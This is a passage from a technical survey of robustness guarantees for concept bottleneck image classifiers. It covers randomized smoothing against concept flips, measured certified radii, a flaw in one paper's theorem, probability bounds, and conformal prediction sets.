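Separate budgets for removed and added concepts suit misread attributes, since misreading a wing colour removes one concept and adds another. With equal flip probabilities of 0.10, certifying a prediction against any two flips requires a vote share of 99.4%. If present concepts are instead removed with probability p₋ = 0.6 and absent ones added with probability p₊ = 0.01, certifying against one removal and one addition requires only 89.0%. However, a label may not win 89% of the votes when most of the bird's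 attributes are missing.

Another option is to apply the noise to whole attributes. Lee and colleagues' method also works for features with several values, so wing colour could be one feature with five possible values. The noise would keep the colour with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise replace it with one of the other four at random. At ρ = 0.10, the colour stays the same 90% of the time, whereas flipping five binary colour concepts separately leaves all five unchanged only 59% of the time, and most of the changes produce a wing with two colours or none. With attribute noise, the base classifier votes only on birds that could exist, and certifying robustness to one misread colour requires a vote share of 98.6%.

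*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) reduces the damage differently, by adding noise only to a random subset of an object's parts, such as some of the pixels in an image. This gave better combinations of accuracy and certified robustness against attacks that change only a few parts. Groups of related concepts could serve as the parts, but the paper tests the method only on images and graphs.

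### Where the theorem goes beyond its proof

All of this assumes hard concepts, where the label predictor receives only a vector of 0s and 1s. Zhang and colleagues work with soft scores, and they state a stronger theorem than they prove.

The generator represents each concept by a pair of scores, one for "present" and one for "absent". To flip a concept, the method swaps the two scores, so (0.9, 0.1) becomes (0.1, 0.9). The derivation compares the votes at two vectors that differ only by such swaps. This works because both vectors lead to the same set of noisy copies.

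The theorem, however, covers every concept vector that differs from the original in at most Δ places after each concept is rounded to present or absent. Many of those vectors are not swaps of the original. For example, the pairs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) both round to "present", but swapping the scores in one does not produce the other. Their noisy copies have no scores in common, so the votes at one don't constrain the votes at the other.

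A small example shows that the theorem is false as stated. There is a single concept with two scores, and the classifier outputs A if the larger score is above 0.8 and B otherwise. At (0.9, 0.1), every noisy copy gets the label A, because swapping the scores does not change the larger one. With enough samples, the method certifies A against a flip. At (0.6, 0.4), every noisy copy gets the label B. The two vectors round to the same concept but get different labels, which the theorem rules out.

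Real mistakes are unlikely to be exact swaps. A concept predictor that misses a white throat might change the scores from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.3, 0.7), and the derivation does not cover that vector. Zhang and colleagues end their derivation with the narrower claim that the prediction is unchanged under all swaps within the certified radius, and their reported radii are valid in this sense.

The theorem becomes true if the model rounds the concepts before using them. Each pair would become (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the noise would swap these fixed values. All vectors that round to the same concepts would then give the same input, and any two rounded inputs would differ only by swaps. However, rounding discards the information in the soft scores, which may make the label predictor or generator less accurate.

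## Certified flip budgets measured in experiments

Zhang and colleagues appear to have published the only measured certificates for concept flips. A standard image classifier has no concepts to flip, so to compare one with a concept bottleneck model, they flipped concepts inside an image generator and ran both classifiers on the resulting images.

### Flipping concepts in a generator

An image generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture. Partway through the generator, an added encoder converts the internal features into concept scores, and a decoder converts the scores back into features. The method flips concepts between these two steps, and the generator then produces a new picture. The experiments used StyleGAN with 15 concepts for birds and BigGAN with 18 concepts for RIVAL-10.

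Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50, a common image network, with a post-hoc concept bottleneck model built on the same ResNet-50. They kept only generated pictures that both models labelled the same way, and used the shared label as the reference. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes pictures the models disagreed about, which were probably harder. Each certificate used 1,000 noisy copies, and the results are averages over five random, possibly overlapping subsets of 200 pictures each.

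These certificates cover changes to a picture's attributes, not errors in the bottleneck's concept predictions. When the generator flips "striped chest", the bottleneck model receives a new picture and predicts all its concepts again. One flip in the generator could change several of those predictions or none. A certified radius of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the label would stay the same if the concept predictor got one concept wrong.

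### The measured radii

The table gives the average certified radius over pictures whose smoothed label matched the reference label:

| ρ | Birds, standard | Birds, bottleneck | RIVAL-10, standard | RIVAL-10, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.834 | 1.822 |
| 0.20 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 3.000 | 3.084 |

Neither model has a consistent advantage. The largest difference on birds, 0.009 against 0.002, amounts to at most one or two pictures in each subset of 200. On RIVAL-10, the standard network is slightly ahead at ρ = 0.10 and the bottleneck model at ρ = 0.20.

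On the bird dataset, the average radius was 0.001, so about one picture in a thousand had a certificate for a single flip, whereas every picture in RIVAL-10 had one at ρ = 0.05.

### Why almost no bird has a certificate

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often random flips changed the label without smoothing. On birds, one flip changed 42.7% of the standard network's labels and 45.0% of the bottleneck model's. Two flips changed 58.4% and 60.9%, and five changed 77.7% and 80.1%. Only the difference at five flips remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing many settings.

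These figures give a rough estimate of the vote shares. With 15 concepts and ρ = 0.05, about 46% of the noisy copies have no flips, 37% have one, 13% have two and 4% have more. Copies with no flips keep the label, and in the standard network so do 57% of those with one flip. Across all copies, the average vote share is about 0.74 for the standard network and 0.73 for the bottleneck model. Certifying a prediction against one flip requires a vote share of 0.974 if the other votes all go to one rival. A bird would reach that share if it kept its label in about 95% of the copies with at least one flip.

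With 200 classes and 1,000 samples, a vote share of 0.74 is too low to certify one flip, even if the other votes are spread over many species. At that share, certification requires that no rival species have more than about 0.2% of the votes, but the upper bound on a species' vote share is about 0.9% even if it gets no votes.

Most of the missing certificates probably reflect real fragility rather than a weak proof. If a random flip changes the label 43% of the time, then on average more than six of the 15 possible single flips change it, and a radius of 1 requires that none do. The 43% is for the unsmoothed network, but smoothing changes little at this noise level. When a flip gives the bird a new label, 46% of the noisy copies of the altered bird are exact copies and so vote for the new label. The same kind of certificate works well on easier problems, such as classifying handwritten digits,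 which Lee and colleagues tested.

It is unclear whether this fragility is a fault, because flipping an attribute changes the generated bird, which may then really look more like another of the 200 species. The classifiers' labels also seem unstable on generated birds in general. The mildest noise that Zhang and colleagues added to the latent vector flipped only 0.40 of the 15 concepts on average but changed 27% of the standard network's labels and 31% of the bottleneck model's. The near-zero radii are therefore weak evidence about how misread concepts in real photographs would affect a label predictor.

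On RIVAL-10, one random flip changed none of the sampled labels, and ten flips changed only about 6%. The pictures still changed. One flip moved the bottleneck model's concept scores by an average distance of 1.84 on RIVAL-10 and 1.87 on birds, although the two scales may not be strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stability to how distinct the ten classes are. The generator, BigGAN, might also contribute, because it normally receives the class it should draw as a separate input. If that input stayed fixed during the flips, a picture of a truck would tend to remain a truck even if its wheels changed.

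### What 1,000 votes can certify

The RIVAL-10 radii are so high that the sampling cap limits them. This calculation from the paper's formulas shows how quickly the radius falls below the cap when a few of the 1,000 votes dissent. It uses ten classes and 95% confidence, and assumes that all dissenting votes go to one rival:

| Votes for the winning label | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.10 | ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
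| 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 999 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 990 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 970 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.05, every RIVAL-10 picture reached the cap in the top row, so the true radii could be much larger.

At ρ = 0.10, a radius of 2 requires a unanimous vote, and a single dissenting vote reduces the radius to 1. The standard network's average radius of 1.834 therefore means that the vote was unanimous for about 83% of the pictures, if the others all had a radius of 1.

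At ρ = 0.20, a single dissenting vote reduces the radius from 4 to 2, and no vote count gives a radius of 3. The reported average of 3.000 would result if half the pictures had a radius of 4 and half had a radius of 2. If the bottleneck model's pictures also all had a radius of 4 or 2, its average of 3.084 would mean that about 54% of its votes were unanimous.

With 10,000 samples, the caps would rise to 2, 3 and 6 flips. That would take ten times as many generated pictures, and the default concept-flip experiment already used about 1.6 million.

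### Adding classes

To study class similarity, Zhang and colleagues added five or ten ImageNet classes to the original ten in RIVAL-10 and kept the same 18 concepts. A language model suggested classes similar or dissimilar to the originals, and the researchers estimated similarity from the distances between the classes' average ResNet-50 features.

At ρ = 0.10, adding five dissimilar classes lowers the standard network's measured average radius from 1.834 to 0.954. Much of this drop is a statistical side effect. The method divides its 5% error allowance among all the classes, so more classes mean wider confidence bounds. With 15 or 20 classes, the radius is capped at 1, 1 and 4 flips for the three noise levels. At ρ = 0.10, a picture can therefore no longer have a radius of 2, however robust the classifier is.

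The experiment used slightly too few samples to reach the higher cap. Certifying two flips at ρ = 0.10 takes a unanimous vote over 968 samples for 10 classes, 1,034 for 15 and 1,080 for 20. Using 1,100 samples would have kept the cap at 2 for all three class counts.

Because the cap is 1, each radius in the enlarged tasks is either 0 or 1 at this noise level. Multiplying the average radius by the share of pictures whose smoothed label matches the reference label therefore gives the share of all pictures that match and are certified against one flip. The products are approximate because the published figures are averages over subsets:

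| Added classes | Standard: matching label | Standard: also certified for one flip | Bottleneck: matching label | Bottleneck: also certified for one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dissimilar | 100.0% | 95% | 100.0% | 97% |
| 5 similar | 88.3% | 82% | 91.3% | 85% |
| 10 dissimilar | 99.8% | 96% | 100.0% | 90% |
| 10 similar | 89.6% | 74% | 92.7% | 85% |

Similar classes make certification harder. With five added classes, the standard network's certified share is about 13 percentage points lower when the classes are similar than when they are dissimilar. The average radius is only slightly lower, at 0.930 against 0.954, because it leaves out the pictures that the smoothed classifier got wrong or abstained on.

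The pattern changes at ρ = 0.20, where the cap is 4 for all these tasks. The standard network's average radius fell from 3.000 to 2.832 with five added dissimilar classes and to 2.478 with five added similar ones. With ten added classes, the average radius was lower for dissimilar classes (1.529) than for similar ones (2.600). The cap can't explain this difference, and nearly all the smoothed labels in the dissimilar task still matched the reference.

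This may be because dissimilar classes matter mainly after many flips. Zhang and colleagues repeated the random-flip tests with another network, DenseNet-161. With ten dissimilar classes, one flip changed 0.15% of its labels and ten flips changed 35.5%. With ten similar classes, the figures were 5.5% and 14.1%. Perhaps a heavily altered picture no longer resembles any of the original classes, so the network assigns it to an unrelated one.

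Zhang and colleagues suggest that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes are similar. The table gives some support for this, since the bottleneck model has a larger certified share in both tasks with similar classes. In the task with five similar classes, it also lost fewer labels to two random flips, 9.3% compared with 12.7%. But with DenseNet-161 and ten similar classes, the bottleneck model lost more, 11.1% compared with 7.4%. It also had no clear advantage on birds, where many of the species are similar. Any advantage seems to depend on the network and the task.

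### Larger concept vocabularies

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the ten original classes and used a language model to suggest more concepts, expanding the vocabulary from 18 to 27 and then 36. The sampling caps stayed the same because the number of classes did not change. Each cell gives the standard network first and the bottleneck model second:

| Concepts | Average radius, ρ = 0.10 | Average radius, ρ = 0.20 | Labels changed by ten random flips |
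|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.83 / 1.82 | 3.00 / 3.08 | 5.8% / 5.7% |
| 27 | 1.45 / 1.45 | 2.00 / 2.01 | 9.4% / 9.3% |
| 36 | 1.66 / 1.62 | 2.15 / 2.20 | 2.7% / 3.1% |

The certified radius is smaller with 27 concepts than with 18, and partly recovers at 36. Noisy copies also contain more flips when there are more concepts. At ρ = 0.20, they average 3.6 flips with 18 concepts, 5.4 with 27 and 7.2 with 36. Ten random flips did the least damage with 36 concepts, but the certified radii were smaller than with 18, possibly because the noisy copies contained twice as many flips.

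A fairer comparison would keep the expected number of flips equal by lowering ρ as the vocabulary grows. But a lower ρ raises the vote share needed for a certificate, so the sampling cap could become the main limit again.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that some flips in the 27-concept version affect redundant concepts that the bottleneck model barely uses, while the 36-concept version may add correlated ones. This is hard to test with only one vocabulary of each size. Each vocabulary also needs its own encoder and decoder in the generator, so some of the differences may come from how well those parts learned their concepts.

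### Certificates in the latent space

Zhang and colleagues also certified the classifiers against small changes to the latent vector, which can alter the pose, background or any other part of the picture. Here the method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the vector, draws a picture from each noisy copy and takes a vote. The certified radius is a Euclidean distance:

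R = (σ / 2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where p_A is a lower bound on the winning label's vote share and p_B is an upper bound on the runner-up's. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, it converts 0.9 to about 1.28 and 0.1 to about −1.28, so shares of 90% and 10% give a radius of 1.28σ.

Cohen and colleagues proved this formula for any classifier, so it applies when the generator and classifier are treated as one function of the latent vector. They also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the vote shares alone.

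On birds, the standard network usually did better. The last column is a calculation of the radius that a unanimous vote would give with 200 classes:

| σ | Standard: matching label | Standard: average radius | Bottleneck: matching label | Bottleneck: average radius | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.023 | 97.4% | 0.022 | 0.024 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.075 | 84.9% | 0.067 | 0.118 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.103 | 77.2% | 0.092 | 0.237 |
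| 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.126 | 57.1% | 0.118 | 0.710 |

At σ = 0.01, both models are close to the cap. At higher noise levels they are well below it, so the differences there are more informative about the classifiers. StyleGAN's latent vectors normally have 512 entries, and a random one has a length of about 22.6, so even the largest average radius in the table is little more than half a percent of that length.

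On RIVAL-10, both models had an average radius of 0.246 at σ = 0.10, with no variation between subsets to four decimal places. Every vote must have been unanimous, so the result gives only a lower limit on how robust the models are. (The paper's stated settings would give a cap of 0.251 for ten classes, while 0.246 fits a stricter error allowance of 0.001 per bound.)

Latent noise also flips concepts, although the paper presents it as a geometric change and concept flips as a semantic one. In the tests without smoothing, the strongest latent noise flipped an average of 4.1 of the 15 bird concepts and 8.4 of the 18 RIVAL-10 concepts. On RIVAL-10, it changed 0.02% of labels, while flipping ten concepts directly changed about 6%. Latent noise may produce more natural combinations of concepts, since the generator was trained to produce images from random latent vectors.

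Others had already used generators for certification. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) adds Gaussian noise to a generator's latent vector and otherwise follows Cohen and colleagues' procedure almost exactly. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) restricts the noise to chosen semantic directions and can vary the amount by direction, so its certificate covers only changes along those directions. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) also represents changes such as a different weather filter or closed eyes as directions in latent space. Its method works with complete verification, which avoids sampling and false alarms from loose bounds.

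*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) comes closer to certifying a concept predictor. It gradually adds a moustache to a generated face and checks a detector of 40 facial attributes along the whole path. It proves that 30 attributes, including "bald" and "young", are unaffected, and finds that "no beard" is not fully robust. A similar check on a bottleneck model could show which concepts change when the generator edits one attribute, but it would cover only a single path from one face.

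### How average radius can mislead

Zhang and colleagues also tested PixPNet, a network that classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned prototypes. This was the experiment with ten bird concepts, on 400 generated pictures that PixPNet and the ResNet labelled the same way. Here they also report the share of all 400 pictures that kept the reference label and had a certified radius of at least 1:

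| ρ | ResNet: average radius | ResNet: certified for one flip | PixPNet: average radius | PixPNet: certified for one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.013 | 1.25% | 0.015 | 1.50% |
| 0.10 | 0.013 | 1.00% | 0.021 | 1.50% |
| 0.20 | 0.061 | 1.50% | 0.053 | 1.25% |
| 0.30 | 0.220 | 1.75% | 0.222 | 1.50% |

The certified share is between 1.00% and 1.75% throughout, or four to seven pictures out of 400, because the votes were again far too divided. At ρ = 0.10, the ResNet gave a different label to 34% of the noisy copies, so its average vote share was about 66%. Certifying one flip requires 94.4% when there is a single rival label.

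As ρ rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the ResNet's average radius grows almost eighteenfold, but the number of certified pictures rises only from five to seven. The average grows mainly because it covers 50 pictures at ρ = 0.30, compared with all 400 at ρ = 0.05. PixPNet's average rises in the same way, although the model has six certified pictures at both noise levels.

A constant classifier would score even higher on this measure. Its votes are always unanimous, so its average radius over correctly labelled pictures equals the sampling cap at every noise level.

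Counting wrong labels as a radius of 0 helps but doesn't solve the problem. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that, with this rule and Gaussian noise, a constant classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius if the method takes enough samples. In one example, with two equally common classes and σ = 1, they compare a constant classifier with one whose correct label has a 90% vote share on every input. The constant classifier has the larger average with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the smaller with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the larger again with 200 (0.913 against 0.909).

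The average also rises when a model improves on inputs that are already easy. With 100,000 samples and σ = 1, raising a vote share from 99% to 99.9% increases the certified radius from about 2.3 to 3.0. Raising another input's vote share from 0 to 76% adds the same amount to the average, even though it corrects a wrong label. When Sun and colleagues compared training methods, the ones designed for smoothing did better than simple training with Gaussian noise on easy inputs but worse on hard ones.

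They recommend reporting the distribution of vote shares for the correct label instead. For concept flips, this would show how many images narrowly missed a certificate and how many missed it by a wide margin. Readers could also calculate the radii for other sample sizes, which they can't do from a single average.

### Other certificates for concept flips

ConceptGuard, the voting defence by Lai and colleagues, has the only other certificate that is designed for concept bottleneck models and measured as a number of binary concepts. Besides the rule for single inputs, Lai and colleagues propose a joint certificate for a whole test set. A backdoor trigger uses the same concepts in every image, so it can affect only the same few groups each time. The method tries every choice of affected groups, computes the guaranteed accuracy for each, and reports the lowest value.

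The joint certificate can certify more than treating each image separately, because one trigger can't attack a different set of groups in every image. It doesn't cover ordinary concept errors, which can affect different groups in different images, since one photograph may hide the wings and another the head. Lai and colleagues give no measured results for the joint certificate either.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how many flips in its own predicted concepts an ordinary concept bottleneck model can withstand. This would be easy to measure for a linear label predictor with hard concepts. Sorting the flips for all 5,794 photographs in CUB's standard test set would take about 130 million simple calculations, which an ordinary computer could do in seconds, and there would be no sampling cap.

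## Probability bounds when concept errors are random

A certificate of radius r must hold for the most damaging set of r flips, even if the concept predictor almost never makes those mistakes. When errors are random rather than adversarial, it can be enough to know that they rarely change the label. Probability bounds give this weaker guarantee, and they can be informative even for predictions with a certified radius of 0.

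### From a flip budget to a probability

If no set of r or fewer flips can change a label, the label can change only when more than r concepts are wrong. Therefore

P(label changes) ≤ P(more than r concepts are wrong).

Suppose a model has 15 concepts and gets each one wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. It then makes no errors in 46.3% of cases, one in 36.6% and two in 13.5%. A budget of one flip covers 82.9% of cases, and a budget of two covers 96.4%.

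These figures assume the errors are independent. Markov's inequality gives a bound without that assumption. If a nonnegative count has an average of m, the probability that it is a or more is at most m/a. The average here is 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 errors, so the probability of two or more is at most 0.375, and a budget of one error covers at least 62.5% of cases.

| Flip budget | Cases covered, independent errors | Cases covered, any correlation |
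|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.3% | at least 25.0% |
| 1 | 82.9% | at least 62.5% |
| 2 | 96.4% | at least 75.0% |
| 3 | 99.5% | at least 81.3% |

The right-hand column can't be improved without knowing more about the errors. If a model makes two errors in 37.5% of photographs and none in the rest, the average is 0.75 and a budget of one error covers exactly 62.5% of photographs. But correlation between errors can also increase coverage. If all 15 concepts are wrong in 5% of photographs and none are wrong in the rest, the average is still 0.75, but 95% of photographs have no errors.

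The difference is larger with 112 concepts and an error rate of 3.4%, as in the independently trained bird model. A budget of four covers 66.7% of photographs if errors are independent, but only 23.8% under Markov's inequality. Covering 95% takes a budget of seven with independent errors and 76 with Markov's inequality. With only 112 concepts, no two species can both tolerate 76 flips.

A model of how concepts depend on one another can narrow this gap. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) replaces separate concept predictions with a joint distribution, and *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes how the covariances of that distribution let a correction to one concept also update related ones. Errors sampled from such a distribution would occur together in realistic ways if the model has learned the dependencies correctly.

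Photographs with many concept errors may also have small certified radii, so multiplying the two rates as if they were independent could give the wrong answer. The sum of the failure rates is an upper bound on the share of photographs with at least one problem, even if the problems are correlated. If 20% of photographs have a radius of 0 and 17.1% have more than one error, at least 62.9% have neither problem.

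A probability bound based on an error budget is often pessimistic because it counts every set of errors larger than the budget as a label change. The earlier example with six concepts has a certified radius of 1. If each concept is independently wrong 10% of the time, more than one is wrong in 11.4% of cases, but the label changes in only 1.1%.

### Estimating the rate directly

Sampling can estimate the rate of label changes without a flip budget. One draws many sets of errors from a chosen distribution, applies each set to the concept vector, and counts how often the predicted label changes. The Clopper–Pearson method then turns the count into an upper bound on the true rate.

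If none of n samples changes the label, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a label change is the p at which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. No change in 1,000 samples gives an upper bound of about 0.3%. In the six-concept example, about 11 of 1,000 samples would change the label, which gives an upper bound of about 1.8%. This is much closer to the true probability of 1.1% than the flip budget's bound of 11.4% is.

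Unlike randomised smoothing, direct estimation keeps the original label predictor and bounds only how often random errors change its answer.

Direct estimation can miss rare but damaging combinations of concept errors. If the label changes only when four particular concepts are all wrong, and each has an independent error rate of 3.4%, the label changes about once in 750,000 cases. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. Missing it hardly matters when errors are accidental, but an attacker could search for those four flips.

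The result also depends on the chosen distribution. Independent flips would rarely produce a brown wing misread as black, because that takes two specific flips at once. A more realistic test could record which concepts the model gets wrong together on annotated photographs and apply those sets of errors to other concept vectors. The bound also depends on the number of samples. With the 100 repetitions in the noise test from *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, even an image whose label never changed would have an upper bound of about 3% on the probability of a label change.

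### PROVEN and random pixel noise

Probabilistic certificates were first developed for changes to images. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) starts from verification tools that compute a linear lower bound on the predicted class's lead over a rival, valid as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. If the bound equals μ at the original image and has coefficient aᵢ for pixel i, the worst possible noise lowers it by ε Σ|aᵢ|, so a worst-case certificate requires μ > ε Σ|aᵢ|.

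Random noise rarely pushes every pixel in the most harmful direction at once. For independent noise that is symmetric around zero, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(predicted class stays ahead) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε² Σaᵢ²)).

With 784 pixels and equal coefficients a, a worst-case guarantee requires a lead of 784εa, but a guarantee with 99.99% probability requires only about 120εa. The actual gain is smaller because the linear bound becomes looser as ε grows. For one small network that reads handwritten digits, the certified ε rose 79%, from 0.027 to 0.049. For a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, it rose 11%. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 75% increased the certified ε very little further.

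The description of the experiments leaves some doubt about these gains. Weng and colleagues write that they limited the noise to the range already certified in the worst case, where the label can't change. The gains are meaningful only if the noise covered the larger range, as the theorem assumes.

Hoeffding's inequality also applies to concept flips with a linear label predictor, where the lead is exactly linear. However, the bound is loose with so few concepts. In the six-concept example with 10% errors, it bounds the chance of a label change at 16.2%, while the flip budget gives a tighter bound of 11.4%.

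### CC-Cert and random transformations

Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, certify ordinary classifiers against random rotations, changes in brightness and similar transformations. Their method measures Z, the largest change in any class's predicted probability. The label can't change while Z is smaller than d, half the gap between the two highest probabilities. Applying Markov's inequality to e^(tZ) gives

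P(Z ≥ d) ≤ E[e^(tZ)] / e^(td)

for any positive t, and the method picks the t that gives the smallest bound. It estimates the average from 200 random transformations, repeats this 30 times, takes the largest result and divides it by 0.9 as a safety margin.

On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10 degrees, an ordinary network classified 73.4% of test images correctly at every angle tried. The method certified 71.0% when the failure probability had to be below 10⁻⁴, and 64.6% when it had to be below 10⁻¹⁰.

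No method can establish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from 6,000 samples without a strong assumption. If one transformation in 100,000 changed the label, 6,000 samples would include no such transformation 94% of the time. Pautov and colleagues assume that the standard deviation of e^(tZ) is about as large as its average, which rules out rare, extreme values. In two of their 36 tests, the share of images certified was higher than the share that survived every setting tried. In one of these, which combined scaling with brightness changes on CIFAR-10, 10.4% of images were certified and 10.2% survived. If both figures came from the same 500 images, at least one image with a certified failure probability below 10⁻¹⁰ had failed at one of the settings tried.

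The assumption is even riskier for concept flips, because a rare combination of flips can change the output suddenly. Direct estimation gives weaker bounds but doesn't need the assumption.

### Adding up safe regions

Later methods avoid both the assumption and the looseness of a single linear bound. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues divide the input space into boxes and try to prove each box entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The total probability of the safe boxes is a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of a safe output, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes is an upper limit. The method keeps splitting the most probable undecided box until the two limits are close. It was up to ten times as fast as a basic version of this approach on tasks such as controlling a rocket lander.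 Inputs with many dimensions remain difficult for this family of methods. *BaB-prob* (2025) instead splits the problem by the signals inside the network, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses cases where the distribution of the perturbations is unknown.

With binary concepts, a box fixes some concepts and leaves the others free. In the six-concept example, the label cannot change when the two most influential concepts are right, because the other four can lower its lead of 3.2 by at most 2.0. That box has a probability of 81%. The label also cannot change if exactly one of those two is wrong but the third concept is right, which adds two boxes of 8.1% each. The three boxes total 97.2%, so the label changes in at most 2.8% of cases. Computing this bound requires no sampling.

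### How conformal prediction works

The methods so far need a distribution of errors. Conformal prediction instead uses past cases to estimate how wrong a model tends to be. It returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the true one.

Split conformal prediction needs a calibration set of annotated examples that the model did not train on. Each example gets a score that measures how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the true label. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90% for the chance that the prediction set contains the true label, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The prediction set for a new photograph contains every label whose score is at or below the threshold. In general, with n examples and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding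 up.

The proof requires the calibration examples and the new photograph to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (ignoring ties), so it is among the lowest 90 with 90% probability. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model produces large sets.

The guarantee, known as coverage, is an average over photographs. If 80% of photographs are easy and their sets always contain the true label, coverage can be 90% even though the sets for the hard photographs contain it only half the time. Attacked images are not exchangeable with the calibration set, and photographs from a new place or camera may not be either. Some conformal methods still certify coverage under limited image changes.

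Conformal prediction can also set a flip budget. If the score is the number of wrong concepts and the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 6, a new photograph has at most six wrong concepts with a probability of at least 90%. This bound holds however the errors are correlated, and it avoids the looseness of Markov's inequality.

### From concept sets to label sets

*Towards Modeling Uncertainties of Self-explaining Neural Networks via Conformal Prediction* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to concept bottleneck models and similar networks. In one version, the score is the sum of the differences between the predicted and true concept values. The label set then contains every label the model could give if the concept values changed by a total of no more than the threshold.

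Qian and colleagues state that the label set contains the true label at least at the target rate. This claim also requires the label predictor to give the true label when all the concepts are right. A label predictor that always returned "sparrow" would produce only the set {sparrow}, whatever the bird was. The method also uses an attack-like search to decide which labels are reachable, and failing to find a label does not prove that it is unreachable.

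In the experiments, the concepts were either handwritten digits, with ranges such as 4–5 as labels, or the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with 20 broader groups as labels. At an allowed miss rate of 10%, the concept sets missed the true concept 9.4% and 9.1% of the time. On CIFAR-100, 84.7% of the label sets contained only the true label, compared with 80.5% for ordinary conformal prediction on the labels. (This doesn't contradict the 90% target, because it leaves out larger sets that also contained the true label.)

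The prototype model in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* returned an empty set for more than half of the CUB photographs, which the researchers link to much lower accuracy on test photographs than on training ones. The model did better on skin lesions, where its sets contained the true diagnosis 94.4% of the time, close to the 95% target, but included an average of 3.38 of the five diagnoses.

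### Making the two sets agree

A concept set and a label set can contradict each other if a method builds them separately. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, solve this for models whose label predictor follows fixed logical rules. Their method, COCOCO, builds both sets, then removes every concept vector that implies a label outside the label set and every label that no vector in the concept set implies.

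Suppose the task is to add two handwritten digits. The concept set contains (3, 5) and (8, 5), and the label set contains 8 and 9. The pair (8, 5) implies 13, which is not in the label set, and neither pair implies 9. COCOCO therefore keeps only (3, 5) and 8. A single pass is always enough to make the sets consistent.

If the original label set misses the truth with probability at most α and the concept set with probability at most β, each revised set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α − β. This assumes that the rules give the true label from the true concepts. With α = β = 0.1, the guarantee is 80%. Bortolotti and colleagues report these results for DeepProbLog, which combines a neural concept predictor with logical rules:

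| Task | Possible concept vectors | Average concept set, before → after revision | Concept coverage | Average label set | Label coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest x-rays | 16 | 5.30 → 2.90 | 83% | 1.60 | 88% |
| RIVAL-10 | 128 | 6.33 → 5.85 | 84% | 1.20 | 89% |
| Restaurant reviews | 1,024 | 75.06 → 53.49 | 83% | 2.31 | 87% |
| Sums of two digits | 100 | 100.00 → 12.13 | 90% | 1.55 | 90% |

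Revision lowered concept coverage by 7 to 10 percentage points. When the label set misses the true label, revision removes the true concept vector. The sets still contain the true vector far more often than the plain model's single best guess matches it, which happened only 13% to 47% of the time. But a person can do little with a list of 53 possible concept vectors for a restaurant review.

The chest x-ray task shows how this guarantee differs from a certificate. The label is the number of symptoms present, from 0 to 4, so flipping any one concept prediction changes it, and every certified radius is 0. The label sets still contained the true label 88% of the time.

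The rules for RIVAL-10 are deliberately limited to seven attributes, which can't distinguish cars from trucks or dogs from horses. Bortolotti and colleagues put the chance of recovering the true label from a concept set that contains the true vector at 80%. The guarantee for labels then falls to 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 62%. Actual coverage was 89%, well above the bound.

Large concept vocabularies are a problem for the standard version because it builds a set for each concept and divides the allowed miss rate among them. With 112 concepts and β = 0.1, each set may miss the true value only 0.09% of the time. With fewer than 1,119 calibration examples, every set has to contain both 0 and 1. If 20 concepts remain uncertain, the combined set has about a million vectors.

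A second version avoids dividing the miss rate among the concepts by using e-values, which are non-negative scores whose expected value is at most 1 for the true answer. By Markov's inequality, such a score reaches 1/β with probability at most β. Averaging the e-values of all the concepts gives another e-value, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as concepts are added.

This version also lets the user limit the average size of the sets. On chest x-rays, with limits of two labels and five concept vectors, the label sets averaged 1.80 labels with 91% coverage, and the concept sets averaged 3.57 vectors with 89% coverage. The targets of 82% and 77% that Bortolotti and colleagues compare these with apply to the sets before revision. For the revised sets, the theorem adds the two miss rates, so it guarantees only about 59% coverage plus a correction for cases where both sets miss.

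### What is random in each guarantee

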